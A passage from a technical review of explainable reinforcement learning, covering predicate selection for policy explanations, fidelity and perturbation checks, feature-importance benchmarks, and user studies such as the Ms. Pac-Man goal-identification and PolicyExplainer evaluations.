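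The scores run from 0 to 100, and a large percentage gain can start from a low score. Even a good selection method can't make a very small set of predicates sufficient. With only two predicates, no CartPole policy scored above 38, which corresponds to balancing the pole for about 190 of 500 steps. With three predicates that were 95% accurate, the score was 77.

In MiniGrid, the algorithm selected, on average, three of the four predicates about the direction the agent faces, whereas the variance and greedy methods selected none. Selecting these predicates makes sense because the agent needs to know which way it is facing to decide whether to turn or move forward. The algorithm left out the horizontal positions of the key and the door.

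In other experiments, a neural network predicted the predicates from images. The algorithm, or a variant that allows for prediction errors, was then the best or close to the best in all four tasks tested, including Pong. But an interface usually computes its predicates directly from the state, which is closer to the experiments with true values, so the poor result in Pong there matters when using the method for explanation.

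### From training a policy to explaining one

Raman and colleagues select predicates for a new policy to use and judge them by the reward that policy earns, whereas an explanation interface has to describe an existing policy. They did not test their method for this purpose, so applying it here is an inference, and the ring shows how it can fail.

Suppose an existing agent always heads for state 1, so it moves left from state 2 and right from state 4. "Even" still has an abstraction error of 0, because moving in either direction leads to a state with a reward and is equally good. It also separates four of the five pairs of states with different actions, which satisfies ρ = 0.75. But states 2 and 4 have the same predicate value and different actions, so the interface cannot answer "When do you move left?" A person standing between two of the states would want to know which way the agent will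 go, even though a new policy could ignore the difference without losing anything.

For an existing policy, a more direct method is to count only the pairs with different actions and ignore the Q-values. Raman and colleagues use a similar version for a collection of bird photographs, where D is 1 if two photographs show different species and 0 otherwise. The collection has 312 candidate predicates, from which earlier researchers had selected 112 by hand. The algorithm selected the same 112, and with only 80 it came within 0.6% of the manual selection's performance. The simple variance method also selected those 112, so this test doesn't show that the more elaborate algorithm is necessary.

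An interface could treat the agent's action as the species. The five-row inspection log, which includes the state where a part is within reach but the feed is off, has one inspecting state and four waiting states, so there are four pairs to separate. "Within reach" separates three of them, and the feed and detection separate two each. If the interface can select two predicates, "within reach" and the feed together separate all four pairs, and the minimiser's answer uses the same two.

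With ρ at 0.75, "within reach" alone would be enough, and the interface would lose the distinction about the feed. That might be acceptable for a policy in training, but for an explanation, a developer should start with ρ at 1 and lower it only after looking at the pairs that would stay merged. Counting pairs also gives each recorded combination the same weight, so a developer who cares about particular mistakes can weight those pairs more heavily.

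### Counting features in learned rules

Another approach is to describe the policy with all the candidate features first and then see which ones the description uses. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program that learns logical rules from logged states and actions, using predicates supplied by a user. The program looks for the shortest set of rules that reproduces the actions. A predicate's feature coverage is the fraction of the rules' conditions that use it.

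A developer can calculate feature coverage separately for each action. One of their tasks is a warehouse in which two robots carry shelves to a goal. The rules they print for one trained robot give these figures, leaving out conditions that only compare distances:

| What the predicate describes | Forward | Turn left | Turn right | Load or unload | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot is carrying | 50% | 38% | 50% | 33% | 42% |
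| Where a requested shelf is | 25% | 50% | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Where the goal is | 0% | 13% | 50% | 17% | 13% |
| Where the other robot is | 25% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 13% |

Over ten training runs, the average coverage of the requested shelf's position rose during training and was especially high for loading. The position of the other robot mattered less. Veronese and colleagues also replaced values in the rules at random, for example changing "carrying a requested shelf" to "carrying some other shelf", and measured how much worse the rules matched the agent. Changing the predicate for the other robot reduced the match least, so they suggest a developer could probably remove that predicate.

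They did not report learning the rules again without that predicate, which would be the direct test. The rules also matched only about 30% of the agent's actions in this task, so a predicate that does little in these rules might still be important for the actions they miss. The position of the other robot accounts for a quarter of the conditions for moving forward in the printed rules, and moving forward is when a robot could run into another one. Averaging over all actions makes this position look less important than it is for moving forward.

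Low coverage can also mean that another predicate carries the same information. If "detected" and "within reach" always have the same value, one of them will have a coverage of zero, but removing both would ruin the answer. Coverage also counts conditions as they appear in the rules, so a rule that applies once has as much influence as one that applies a thousand times.

In some tasks, no feature is an obvious one to remove. In a game where two agents keep a third away from a target, most features had similar coverage, and replacing the values of any one feature had little effect. In a driving task, by contrast, the rules hardly ever depended on whether another car was in front or in the same lane. They relied on the distance to other cars and on whether anyone was crossing the intersection.

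### Where the candidate predicates come from

All these methods choose from features or predicates that someone has already supplied. In Hayes and Shah's approach, a developer writes them by hand. *Intention-aware policy graphs* argues that anyone can propose predicates, even without expertise in the task, though experts are likely to need fewer attempts. A user proposes a set, looks at measures such as entropy, and revises the set if too much of the behaviour is still unclear. The paper recommends storing the full states, because a log of predicate values alone can't be converted to a different set later.

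Programs can also generate candidates by splitting each feature at several thresholds. Raman and colleagues obtained 12 candidates this way for CartPole, 44 for MiniGrid and 228 for Pong. If the thresholds come from a decision tree, as in some of Terra and colleagues' experiments, a predicate such as "sugar is high" may depend on a cut-off that means nothing to a doctor.

A language model can propose candidate predicates from a description of the task. According to Raman and colleagues, researchers have mostly used language models this way for tasks such as classifying images, and have done little work on sequences of decisions. Somebody still has to write and check the code that tests each predicate on a state. A predicate such as "the part is damaged" is useless if the robot's state lacks the information needed to compute it.

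Experts and language models are both likely to suggest what ought to matter in a task. If a fault in training makes the robot stop for green parts, they are unlikely to suggest "the part is green". A program that splits the values of each recorded feature into conditions would include it, as long as the log records colour. But that program would miss "the colour matches the order", which requires comparing two features.

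It therefore makes sense to combine the sources, and a long list of candidates adds little time to the selection. When Raman and colleagues doubled the number of candidates in Pong by adding redundant ones, the running time rose by 23%. Removing candidates that users can't understand is harder, and a developer should do that before the selection, or the program may choose them.

### When the needed predicate is missing

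No selection method can compensate for a predicate missing from the candidate list. A developer can check for this before selecting anything by converting the log with all the candidates and counting the abstract states in which the agent takes more than one action. If there are any, every smaller set of predicates will also fail to distinguish the situations in which the agent acts differently. The Decision-Relevant Selection program does not detect this problem, because it merges states that agree on every candidate before comparing pairs.

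An abstract state can be mixed even when no predicate is missing, because some policies choose actions at random. The developer can test for this by putting the agent in exactly the same full state many times. If its action varies, no predicate about the state will account for the difference, and the interface should report probabilities. If the agent has a memory, its action may also depend on what happened earlier. The missing predicate might then be "I have already tried to pick up this part", which requires information from previous steps.

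In the remaining cases, the full states contain a difference that the candidates don't express. The developer can find this difference by fitting a small decision tree to the full states in one mixed abstract state. For the robot that inspects at 20 centimetres and waits at 60, the tree might split at 41. Someone who knows the equipment may recognise this as the camera's maximum focusing distance, and "the part is close enough to focus on" then becomes a new predicate. If nobody can explain the number, the interface can still print it, but users may find the answer harder to remember or apply.

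The check for mixed states won't catch a missing relation between features if the existing predicates can express it at length. For the robot that matches parts to orders, the six predicates about colour, size and material separate every matching combination from every other. A selection method would have to keep all six, and the answer would still have eight clauses. A program can find the shorter answer by adding a candidate relation for every pair of features that take the same kind of value, such as the colour of the part and the colour in the order.

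Adding predicates until no mixed states remain can produce predicates that fit only the decisions already in the log. A predicate such as "this is part number 4,117" would separate one decision from all the others, but it would not help predict what the agent does with the next part. *Intention-aware policy graphs* warns that a more detailed set of predicates spreads the same observations over more abstract states, which makes the estimates for each state less reliable. If most abstract states occur only once in the log, the absence of mixed states is not evidence that the predicates are right. To test them, the developer can collect a second log, count how many of its states fall into abstract states from the first, and check in how many of those the agent takes a different action from the one recorded in the first log.

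## Checking that a shortened answer is true and usable

A computer can find most false answers quickly, while a study with people takes much longer to prepare and run. There is also little point in measuring how well people understand a wrong answer. A developer should therefore run the computer checks before the study with people, and repair an answer that fails a check before moving on.

| Order | Check | Sign of failure |
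|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test the answer on states that played no part in computing it | The agent often acts when the condition is false, or often doesn't act when it is true |
| 2 | Change the features that the answer leaves out | The agent's action changes |
| 3 | Compare answers for near-identical states and for overlapping questions | The reasons change although the action doesn't, or two answers contradict each other |
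| 4 | Ask people to predict the agent | They do no better than people who saw no explanation |

### Testing the answer on new states

The new states should come from separate runs, because consecutive steps of a run are too similar to give an independent test. Suppose the test log has 10,000 states, and the agent takes the action being explained in 1,000 of them. The answer's condition holds in 1,200 states, and the agent takes the action in 900 of those.

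| | Agent acts | Agent does not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition holds | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Condition does not hold | 100 | 8,700 | 8,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The answer overstates in 300 of the 9,000 states where the agent does not act, or 3.3%, and understates in 100 of the 1,000 states where it does, or 10%. But a user doesn't know the action in advance. When the condition holds, they expect the agent to act and are wrong in 300 of 1,200 cases, or 25%. When it does not hold, they expect no action and are wrong in 100 of 8,800 cases, or 1.1%.

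Fidelity doesn't show this difference. The answer agrees with the agent in 96% of states, but "I never act" would agree in 90%. The problem is worse when the action is rare. If the agent acted in only 100 of the 10,000 states and the rates of overstatement and understatement stayed the same, fidelity would rise slightly to 96.6%, but whenever the answer led a user to expect the agent to act, the user would be wrong 79% of the time.

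Researchers often report only the overall figure. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), for example, defines fidelity as the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the original policy choose the same action. In *ReShap* (2026), the recorded runs of one type of agent in two Atari games contained fewer than two distinct actions. A rule that always predicts the same action would have perfect fidelity on such runs, but a user could not learn from it when the agent takes other actions. A developer should therefore record all four counts in the table for each action.

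The counts also have to be large enough. If the condition holds in only 12 independent test states and the agent acts in nine of them, the true rate could be from 43% to 95%. If the agent acts in 900 of 1,200 such states, the true rate is within about 2.5 percentage points of 75%.

If actions are continuous, two policies almost never choose the same action, so a developer needs to measure how far apart their actions are. *ORCAID* (2026) uses the mean squared error on test data, which is the average of the squared differences between the surrogate's actions and the policy's. This average can hide large errors, so the largest error is worth reporting too. For example, a surrogate that is wrong by 0.1 volts in every state has a mean squared error of 0.01, and so does one that is exact in 99 states and wrong by 1 volt in the hundredth.

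The result of this test applies only to conditions like those in the test log. In *xSRL* (2024), which explains agents with graphs of their behaviour, the fidelity of the explained actions fell to 42.8% for one agent when it was under attack. The paper attributes the drop to the agent behaving less consistently. If an interface must answer questions about faults or interference, the developer needs a separate test log for those conditions.

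### Changing the features that the answer leaves out

An answer can be correct in every state of a new log and still omit something the agent depends on. For instance, if the rescue team always clears the obstacle before the drone reaches the fire, the answer "when it detects the fire" will pass the test on any number of new states, even if the drone also depends on the obstacle being cleared.

To find out whether the agent's action also depends on features the answer omits, a program picks states that meet the answer's condition and leaves the features in that condition unchanged. It replaces the values of the remaining features with values from other logged states, then looks up the agent's action. If the action never changes in 200 independent tries, exceptions make up less than about 1.5% of these altered states, by the 3/n rule. If the action does change, somebody has to check whether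 the altered state is possible, because an impossible state is no reason to lengthen an answer for a co-worker.

The program should also change the features the answer keeps, to catch any that are only coincidental, such as the signal lamp that comes on whenever a part is within reach.

According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly use a similar test to compare explanation methods. They remove the features that a method identifies as critical and check whether the agent performs much worse, then remove the others and check that its performance hardly changes. For an interface that describes behaviour, counting changed actions is better than measuring lost reward. An agent that switches from one action to an equally good one loses no reward, but a co-worker who expected the first action will be wrong.

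### A benchmark of feature-importance methods

Only 55 of the 238 works that Saulières reviewed compared their explanations with those of another method. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) built *XRL-Bench*, a common test for methods that score how much each state feature matters to a decision. They compared seven such methods on four tasks whose states are lists of numbers. The largest task, an online basketball game, has 520 features and 52 actions.

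Their masking test replaces the most important features with zeros and measures how often the agent still chooses the same action. It then does the same for the least important features. Their noise test adds small random changes instead and measures how far the agent's output for the action moves. Both tests average over every possible number of changed features. The CartPole results for three of the methods show how much the choice of test matters:

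| Measure | Better if | TabularSHAP | Integrated Gradients | TabularLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action after masking important features | Low | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Same action after masking unimportant features | High | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Change after adding noise to important features | High | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Change after adding noise to unimportant features | Low | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

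Xiong and colleagues' TabularSHAP trains decision trees to copy the agent and calculates Shapley values for the trees. It was the best of the seven methods under masking. With noise, it did worse than most, and the features it ranked as unimportant affected the agent more than those it ranked as important. TabularLIME was among the worst under masking but close to the best with noise.

Xiong and colleagues blame the noise test, which they consider imprecise. But masking a feature by setting it to zero can also mislead, because zero is a meaningful value for many features. In CartPole, a pole angle of zero means the pole is upright. For the inspection robot, a distance of zero to a part would mean the part is against the arm. Replacing the feature's value with one from another logged state avoids this problem.

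In Flappy Bird, where the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, six of the seven methods ranked features in the wrong order, because masking their "important" features changed the action less often than masking their "unimportant" ones. A developer can check an interface's own feature scores for the same reversal. Finding it is a good reason not to tell users that those features explain the action.

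Speed also matters when someone is waiting for an answer. In the basketball game, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds per state, while two of the other methods took about ten seconds.

### Looking for answers that conflict

A decision can have several sufficient feature sets, and the interface should choose among them consistently. Suppose a part moves by a millimetre and the robot still inspects it, but the stated reason changes from "it was within reach" to "the feed was on". Both reasons might be true, but a user would reasonably wonder what had changed. A program can test for consistency by making small changes to logged states and counting how often the answer changes while the action stays the same.

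For numerical feature scores, Xiong and colleagues use a measure called relative input stability:

instability = max ‖(e − e′) / e‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

Here x is the state, x′ is a slightly different state, and e and e′ are their lists of feature scores. The bars stand for the overall size of a list of numbers, and the maximum is over the nearby states. The denominator has a small minimum value to prevent division by zero. An instability of 30 means that a 1% change in the state can change the scores by 30%. The methods ranged from 13.7 to 54.7 in CartPole and from 1.0 to 1.9 in the basketball game. These figures are more useful for comparing methods on one task than for comparing tasks, because dividing by a score close to zero makes a tiny change look large. The ranking of methods also varied by task. GradientSHAP was the second most stable of seven methods in CartPole and the least stable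 of five in Pong.

Stability is not evidence that an answer is true, because an interface that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly stable. The stability check therefore comes after the tests against the agent's behaviour.

Answers to different questions can also contradict each other. For example, "I inspect when a part is detected" and "I wait when no part is within reach" conflict when a part is detected but out of reach. A program can find such overlaps by comparing the answers' clauses, without going through the states. Two clauses overlap unless one requires a predicate to be true and the other requires it to be false, or a rule about the world excludes the combination. Two answers of 20 clauses each require only 400 comparisons. For each overlap, the developer can put the agent in a matching state in the simulator and see which answer is right.

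The answers to "what" and "when" questions should also agree. If the robot "inspects when the feed is on and a part is within reach", then "I inspect" is an incomplete answer to "What do you do when a part is within reach?" If a language model interprets the questions, the developer should ask each one in several wordings and check that the answers match.

### Asking people to predict the agent

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings measure what users think of an explanation, not whether it helps them with a task. They recommend measuring what people can do with the explanation, and including a condition without one to see how well people do by guessing. A developer should also include similar numbers of test states for each action, because if the agent waits in 90% of them, someone who always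 answers "wait" will score 90%.

The task should match the user. A co-worker can read an answer and predict the robot's next action in new situations. To test a "why not" answer, participants can choose which change to the situation would make the agent take the foil. Gyevnar and Towers list both kinds of task. They note that predicting the next action is easy to score but hard to set up when there are many actions, and that the explanation can't include the action itself. They also suggest recording how long people take, but warn that this measure is very noisy.

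To test an explanation meant for engineers, a developer can plant a fault and count how many people find it. An explanation helped find a real fault at the games company NetEase. Computer-controlled fighters in one of its games kept attacking twice before a special move, when an expert player would attack once. Xiong and colleagues used TabularSHAP to examine the second attack and found that the special move was marked as unavailable. A software bug had failed to register that the fighter was still on the ground. After engineers fixed it, the fighters learned the expert sequence. This is a single success without a comparison group, but anyone could verify the repair.

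A test with clinicians should mix good and bad recommendations, and count separately how often they reject good ones and accept bad ones. If an explanation makes them accept more of both kinds, it has only made them more trusting.

#### When ratings and accuracy disagree

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each rewarded for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and picked each agent's goal from the four. They answered four questions for each type of explanation and rated how well they had understood it from 1 to 5.

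| Explanation | Correct goals | Average rating of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting influential parts of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers with it were barely more accurate than chance. The reward forecast had the lowest rating and the second-highest accuracy, but much of that accuracy came from one goal. Only the agent that tried to lose a life had negative rewards, so people could identify its goal from the negative sign.

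Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. They were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and about 38% of those were correct. With the description of the next action, only 20.8% of the "very confident" answers were correct.

The study didn't test answers to "when" or "why not" questions, and identifying a goal is hard for someone who knows only the next action. Some participants also found the instructions or explanations confusing. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence about query-based interfaces, but the gap between how well participants felt they understood and how well they actually did is a strong reason not to rely on ratings.

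Asking people whether they feel able to predict an agent's actions does not replace counting their correct predictions. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated whether they felt able to anticipate the agents' next moves, and diagrams of the causes of individual decisions averaged 4.00. *BXRL* (2026) calls for objective measures and rigorous user studies before anyone claims that an explanation is useful.

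A prediction test can also measure how well people read an explanation rather than how well they understand the agent. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, participants used a decision tree to work out the tree's action in several Ms. Pac-Man states. The correct answers came from the tree, not from the agent it copied. If people read a tree correctly 90% of the time and the tree matches the agent 70% of the time, their answers may match the agent's actions in as few as 60% of cases. *ReShap* also based its four questions on a tree, with inputs such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615". Someone can follow such a tree by comparing numbers without learning anything about the agent.

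### The PolicyExplainer studies

Mishra and colleagues compared PolicyExplainer's visual answers with text from Hayes and Shah's method. They adapted downloaded code for the text method to answer "why", "why not" and "when" questions, and built a simple interface for it. Ten graduate students in computer science, with little or no experience of reinforcement learning, used both systems on the taxi problem. To limit the effect of practice, the researchers varied which system the students used first and chose different states for each system.

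With each system, every student went through nine explanations, three for each type of question. They told the researcher when they thought they understood the agent's decision, and the researcher recorded the time. Afterwards they rated the explanations from 1 to 7.

| Measure | PolicyExplainer | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time for "why" | 39.7 s | 97.8 s |
| Mean time for "why not" | 58.5 s | 86.9 s |
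| Mean time for "when" | 56.2 s | 55.8 s |
| Median rating, "easy to understand" | 7 | 2 |
| Median rating, "helped increase trust in agent" | 7 | 3 |
| Median rating, "easy to mentally process" | 7 | 2.5 |

Because some students gave up on the text for all three types of question, the nearly equal times for "when" questions don't show that the two systems were equally clear.

The ratings are less ambiguous. Every student gave PolicyExplainer a 6 or 7 on all three scales, and all ten preferred it. Mishra and colleagues used a statistical test meant for two separate groups, although the same students rated both systems. This doesn't undermine the finding about preference, because if the students had chosen at random, all ten would pick the same system only about once in 500 studies.

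The students then explored PolicyExplainer freely for ten minutes. All ten found the box-carrying robot the most interesting example because its behaviour was unexpected, and they said that asking questions helped them understand it. Two suggested adding a tutorial or user guide.

The three researchers in HIV and vaccinology found PolicyExplainer easier to use than the text system, and they praised its questions and map of states. One asked whether the agent could adapt to a physician's response. Another wanted confidence values instead of Q-values, and one wanted more annotations for people who don't know computer science. One also thought the system could assist clinicians in low-income countries. In the PolicyExplainer sessions, a visualisation expert operated the interface while the HIV researcher decided what to explore, so their comments don't show that a clinician could use it alone.

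Neither study shows that PolicyExplainer helps people understand an agent correctly. The samples were small, and the students judged their own understanding, as participants did in the study by Struckmeier and colleagues. Participants in the 116-person search-and-rescue study answered prediction questions instead. PolicyExplainer also used short diagrams while the baseline used long text, so short text might have done just as well. The students had more information with PolicyExplainer too, because they could consult its other panels.

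Researchers could separate the effects of length and format by giving four groups short text, long text, short diagrams or long diagrams, giving a fifth group no explanation, and asking everyone to predict the agent's actions in new states. Detecting a rise from 50% to 80% correct takes about 40 independent answers per group, while detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes nearly 400. Several answers from the same person are not independent, so the number of participants matters as well as the number of questions.

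### When to answer, qualify or decline

An interface can give an answer without qualification if the answer's error rates are low enough for the user, changing the omitted features rarely changes the agent's action, and no other answer contradicts it. The developer has to set a separate error limit for each kind of mistake. For someone working beside a robot arm, the limit should be much stricter for unexpected movements than for predicted movements that don't happen.

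If an answer has known exceptions, the interface should qualify it with the figure the user needs. In the numerical example, "I usually inspect when a part is within reach, as I did in 900 of 1,200 recorded cases" is more useful than reporting a fidelity of 96%. If the exceptions share a condition, such as the feed being off, the interface should state that condition.

The wording of an answer should show when the evidence about a condition is incomplete, as the "must" and "may" conditions do in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*. An answer based only on ordinary operation should also include that limit.

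The interface should decline to answer if neither the log nor the simulator covers the situations in the question, or if two answers conflict and nobody has resolved the conflict. It should also decline if the predicates can't separate the agent's actions in the situation the user asks about, unless reporting how often each action occurs would be enough.

When a user asks about one decision, the interface can check its rule before displaying it by applying the rule to the current state and comparing the resulting action with the one the policy chose. This takes a single look-up and catches the cases where a surrogate tree with 99% fidelity is wrong. A clinician asking about one patient needs this check more than high average fidelity. If the two actions differ, the interface can withhold the rule and offer a simulation from that state instead.

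Developers should repeat the computer checks whenever the policy is retrained, since even a small change in behaviour can make an old answer false. If the new answers use different predicates or are much longer, they should repeat the prediction test too.
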